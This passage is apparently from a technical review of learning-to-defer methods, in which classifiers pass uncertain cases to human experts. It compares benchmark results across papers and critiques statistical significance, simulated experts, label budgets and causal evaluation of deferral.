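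Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the confidence comparison first, partly because it outperforms selective prediction, but on human answers it outperformed it on only three of the nine tasks. If an expert is about equally accurate on all inputs, the Bayes rule is a threshold on the classifier's confidence, so estimating the expert's accuracy at each input adds error but no useful information.

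Many of the gaps are too small to interpret. A test split contains about 200 defendants for COMPAS and 240 images for ImageNet-16H, so the standard error from sampling on one split is about 3 points for COMPAS and 2 to 3 points for ImageNet-16H. Averaging over five splits reduces this error less than averaging over five independent datasets would, because the splits reuse the same cases. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 15-point gap between selective prediction and the mixture loss at the highest noise level.

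The alternating method was at a disadvantage because its published version uses the probability of each possible expert answer, and these datasets contain only the answers. On the pneumothorax task, four methods had the same accuracy, perhaps because all of them deferred nearly every case. On the two X-ray tasks not in the table, no method beat the human alone, and the realizable surrogate deferred to the human.

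On the benchmark's realizable linear data, the earlier mixture loss reached 99.2%, compared with 97.9% for the realizable surrogate. This fits the mixture loss's own realizable guarantee and casts doubt on the paper's claim that all prior approaches fail in this setting.

### Six losses over three runs

In 2024, Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared six losses on three of the same datasets. Each entry gives the system accuracy, its standard deviation over three runs and, in parentheses, the coverage.

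| 2024 test | HateSpeech | COMPAS | CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy surrogate | 91.60 ± 0.15 (45%) | 66.33 ± 0.47 (55%) | 96.27 ± 0.51 (64%) |
| One-vs-all | 92.18 ± 0.10 (59%) | 66.33 ± 1.31 (53%) | 96.25 ± 0.45 (68%) |
| Realizable surrogate | 91.83 ± 0.63 (55%) | 66.00 ± 2.27 (70%) | 96.63 ± 0.18 (67%) |
| Earlier general family, generalized cross-entropy | 92.05 ± 0.04 (47%) | 66.67 ± 0.62 (48%) | 96.75 ± 0.55 (66%) |
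| 2024 family, $\rho=0.7$ | 92.20 ± 0.54 (58%) | 66.17 ± 2.01 (56%) | 96.80 ± 0.25 (77%) |
| 2024 family, mean absolute error | 91.97 ± 0.29 (53%) | 66.83 ± 0.85 (55%) | 96.57 ± 0.05 (77%) |

Only two differences in accuracy clearly exceed the variation between runs, both on HateSpeech. The cross-entropy surrogate was 0.58 points less accurate than one-vs-all and 0.45 points less accurate than the earlier general family. Both gaps are at least five times their standard error, but three runs give only a rough estimate of that error, and each dataset allows 15 comparisons between losses.

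The other differences are at most about two standard errors. On COMPAS, the best and worst losses differ by fewer than two of the 200 defendants in a test split. The 2024 family with $\rho=0.7$ has the highest average on HateSpeech, but its runs varied too much to distinguish it even from the cross-entropy surrogate.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong connect these results to their consistency guarantees, but the experiment does not show that realizable consistency helped, because one-vs-all lacks that property and did just as well on HateSpeech.

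Coverage differed more clearly than accuracy. On CIFAR-10H, the system trained with mean absolute error answered 77% of the images itself, compared with 67% for the realizable surrogate, with almost identical accuracy. The standard deviations of both coverage figures were only about 2 points. On HateSpeech, coverage was 14 points higher with one-vs-all than with the cross-entropy surrogate. For a user who pays for the expert's time, these gaps could matter more than the differences in accuracy.

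The ranking of the losses also changed between papers. On HateSpeech, the realizable surrogate was 0.5 points ahead of one-vs-all in 2023 but 0.35 points behind in 2024. On COMPAS, one-vs-all led the cross-entropy surrogate by 1.4 points in 2023 and tied with it in 2024. The tuned parameters in the 2023 benchmark may explain part of these changes.

### What simulated experts build in

The strengths of a class-based expert follow the labels exactly, which favors joint training. The rejector only has to recognize whether an image belongs to one of the expert's $k$ classes, and a small classifier can ignore those classes completely. Human strengths are less likely to cover whole classes.

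Class-based simulations also make the expert's mistakes independent of how difficult an image is within its class. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 20 difficult images out of 100, and the system defers those 20. A simulated expert with a 90% chance of being right on each image gets about 18 of them right, so system accuracy is about 98%. A person could also be right on 90 of the 100 images but make all ten mistakes on the difficult ones, in which case system accuracy would be 90%.

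Real data suggest that people and classifiers struggle with some of the same inputs. In the 2023 benchmark, the best system accuracy on ImageNet-16H fell from 91.2% at the lowest noise level to 75.6% at the highest. If people had remained accurate on noisy images, deferring every image to them would have prevented most of this drop.

Rankings of methods tested with simulated experts carry over only partly to real ones. In 2023, the confidence comparison ranked sixth of seven methods on CIFAR-K but second on CIFAR-10H. The gap between the best and worst methods was 24.5 points on CIFAR-K and 2 points on CIFAR-10H. The choice of network could also have contributed to these differences, because the CIFAR-K test used a small network and the CIFAR-10H test used a large pretrained one.

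In the 2026 tests by Montreuil and colleagues, the classifier trained with the asymmetric softmax loss became less accurate as the number of experts grew, whether the experts were simulated or human. On CIFAR-10H, its accuracy fell from 89% to 47% as the number of human annotators rose from 5 to 20. The same loss had done best in several of the 2023 tests with one expert, so a good result with one expert may not hold with more.

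Some experts based on human labels are also partly simulated. In 2026, Dang and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10H annotations into three groups and treated each group as one expert, who answers with a random label from the group. They then added noise to create artificial areas of expertise, leaving each expert knowledgeable about only four classes and 43% to 45% accurate overall. Their method chose more suitable experts than the baseline did, but this was an easy comparison because the baseline picked an expert at random whenever the classifier's confidence was below 0.5.

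### How many expert answers a system needs

Learning where an expert is strong can take more answers than these datasets contain. If an expert is right 90% of the time, measuring their accuracy on one category to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 140 answers. Covering all 16 categories in ImageNet-16H would take more than 2,200 answers, but the dataset has only 1,200 images. This shortage may be one reason selective prediction did so well there.

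The conformal method in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* needs fewer expert labels because it does not train a deferral rule. In 2025 tests on CIFAR-10H, it was competitive with trained methods while using 3% as many labels. On the skin lesion dataset HAM10000, it used 10.5% as many, and had the highest accuracy with two of three network designs and the second highest with the third. It also took far less time to set up, partly because it started with pretrained models, while the standard deferral methods trained networks from scratch.

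A system can also choose which answers to collect. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) presents a method that chooses, for each training case, which expert to ask and with what probability. If the model class contains a perfect rule, the upper bound on the number of queries grows with the square root of the number of cases, so the bound is about ten times as high for a hundred times as many cases. A refined analysis reduces this to logarithmic growth. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) considers a related problem, in which only a few examples of each expert's decisions are available.

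### Measuring the effect of deferring

High system accuracy does not show that deferral helped, because the classifier might have done just as well alone. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, measure the effect of deferral on the cases sent to the expert. If the classifier's answers to those cases are available, this effect is the expert's accuracy on them minus the classifier's. Multiplying it by the share of cases deferred gives the system's gain in accuracy over the classifier alone.

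For example, a 2-point gain in accuracy could come from deferring 10% of cases to an expert who is 20 points more accurate than the classifier on them, or from deferring all cases to an expert who is 2 points more accurate. The second would require ten times as many consultations.

Palomba and colleagues applied this to seven deferral methods on five datasets, and examined the most accurate method for each dataset in detail. On CIFAR-10H, people were 1.9 points more accurate than the classifier on all images. At 90% coverage, they were 26.5 points more accurate on the deferred images. Deferring a tenth of the images therefore raised system accuracy by about 2.7 points, whereas deferring all of them would have raised it by 1.9. On HateSpeech, people were 1.9 points more accurate overall and 29.5 points more accurate on the deferred examples.

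The results were less favorable on Galaxy Zoo, where the task is to classify galaxies. Deferral reduced accuracy at coverages below 70%. At 80% and 90%, people were 6.8 and 9.6 points more accurate than the classifier on the deferred images, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.036. Palomba and colleagues ran 665 tests, so they required a p-value below about 0.000075. They conclude that deferral would not improve on full automation here. But a threshold this strict makes modest effects hard to detect, so deferring a few images might still help.

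Palomba and colleagues also compared the effects of deferral on the chest X-rays of male and female patients. For men, deferral raised accuracy on the deferred images by up to 26.2 points. For women, the estimates were positive but smaller, and none was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that deferral benefits male patients but not female patients. But a significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in the other do not establish that the effects differ, so this conclusion would need a direct test of the difference.

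When the classifier's answers to deferred cases are unavailable, as can happen in an outside audit, Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, in this case the deferral threshold. If the expert is right on 85% of the cases just above the threshold and the classifier is right on 70% of those just below, deferring raises accuracy there by about 15 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the accuracy of each would change smoothly across the threshold, and it applies only to cases near the threshold.

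The estimated effect also indicates whether the threshold is in the right place. A positive effect means the system should defer more, and a negative effect means it should defer less. On synthetic data, the effect was $-35.6$ points at a coverage of 20% and $+48.5$ points at 60%. It was not significant between 40% and 50%, where system accuracy was highest. On the real datasets, most estimates were not significant, partly because too few test cases lay near the threshold.

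This approach still relies on how people answer under test conditions. In most benchmarks, they answered without knowing that a system had deferred the case to them. Palomba and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bondi and colleagues on detecting animals in camera-trap photos, in which performance depended on how the system communicated its decision to defer.
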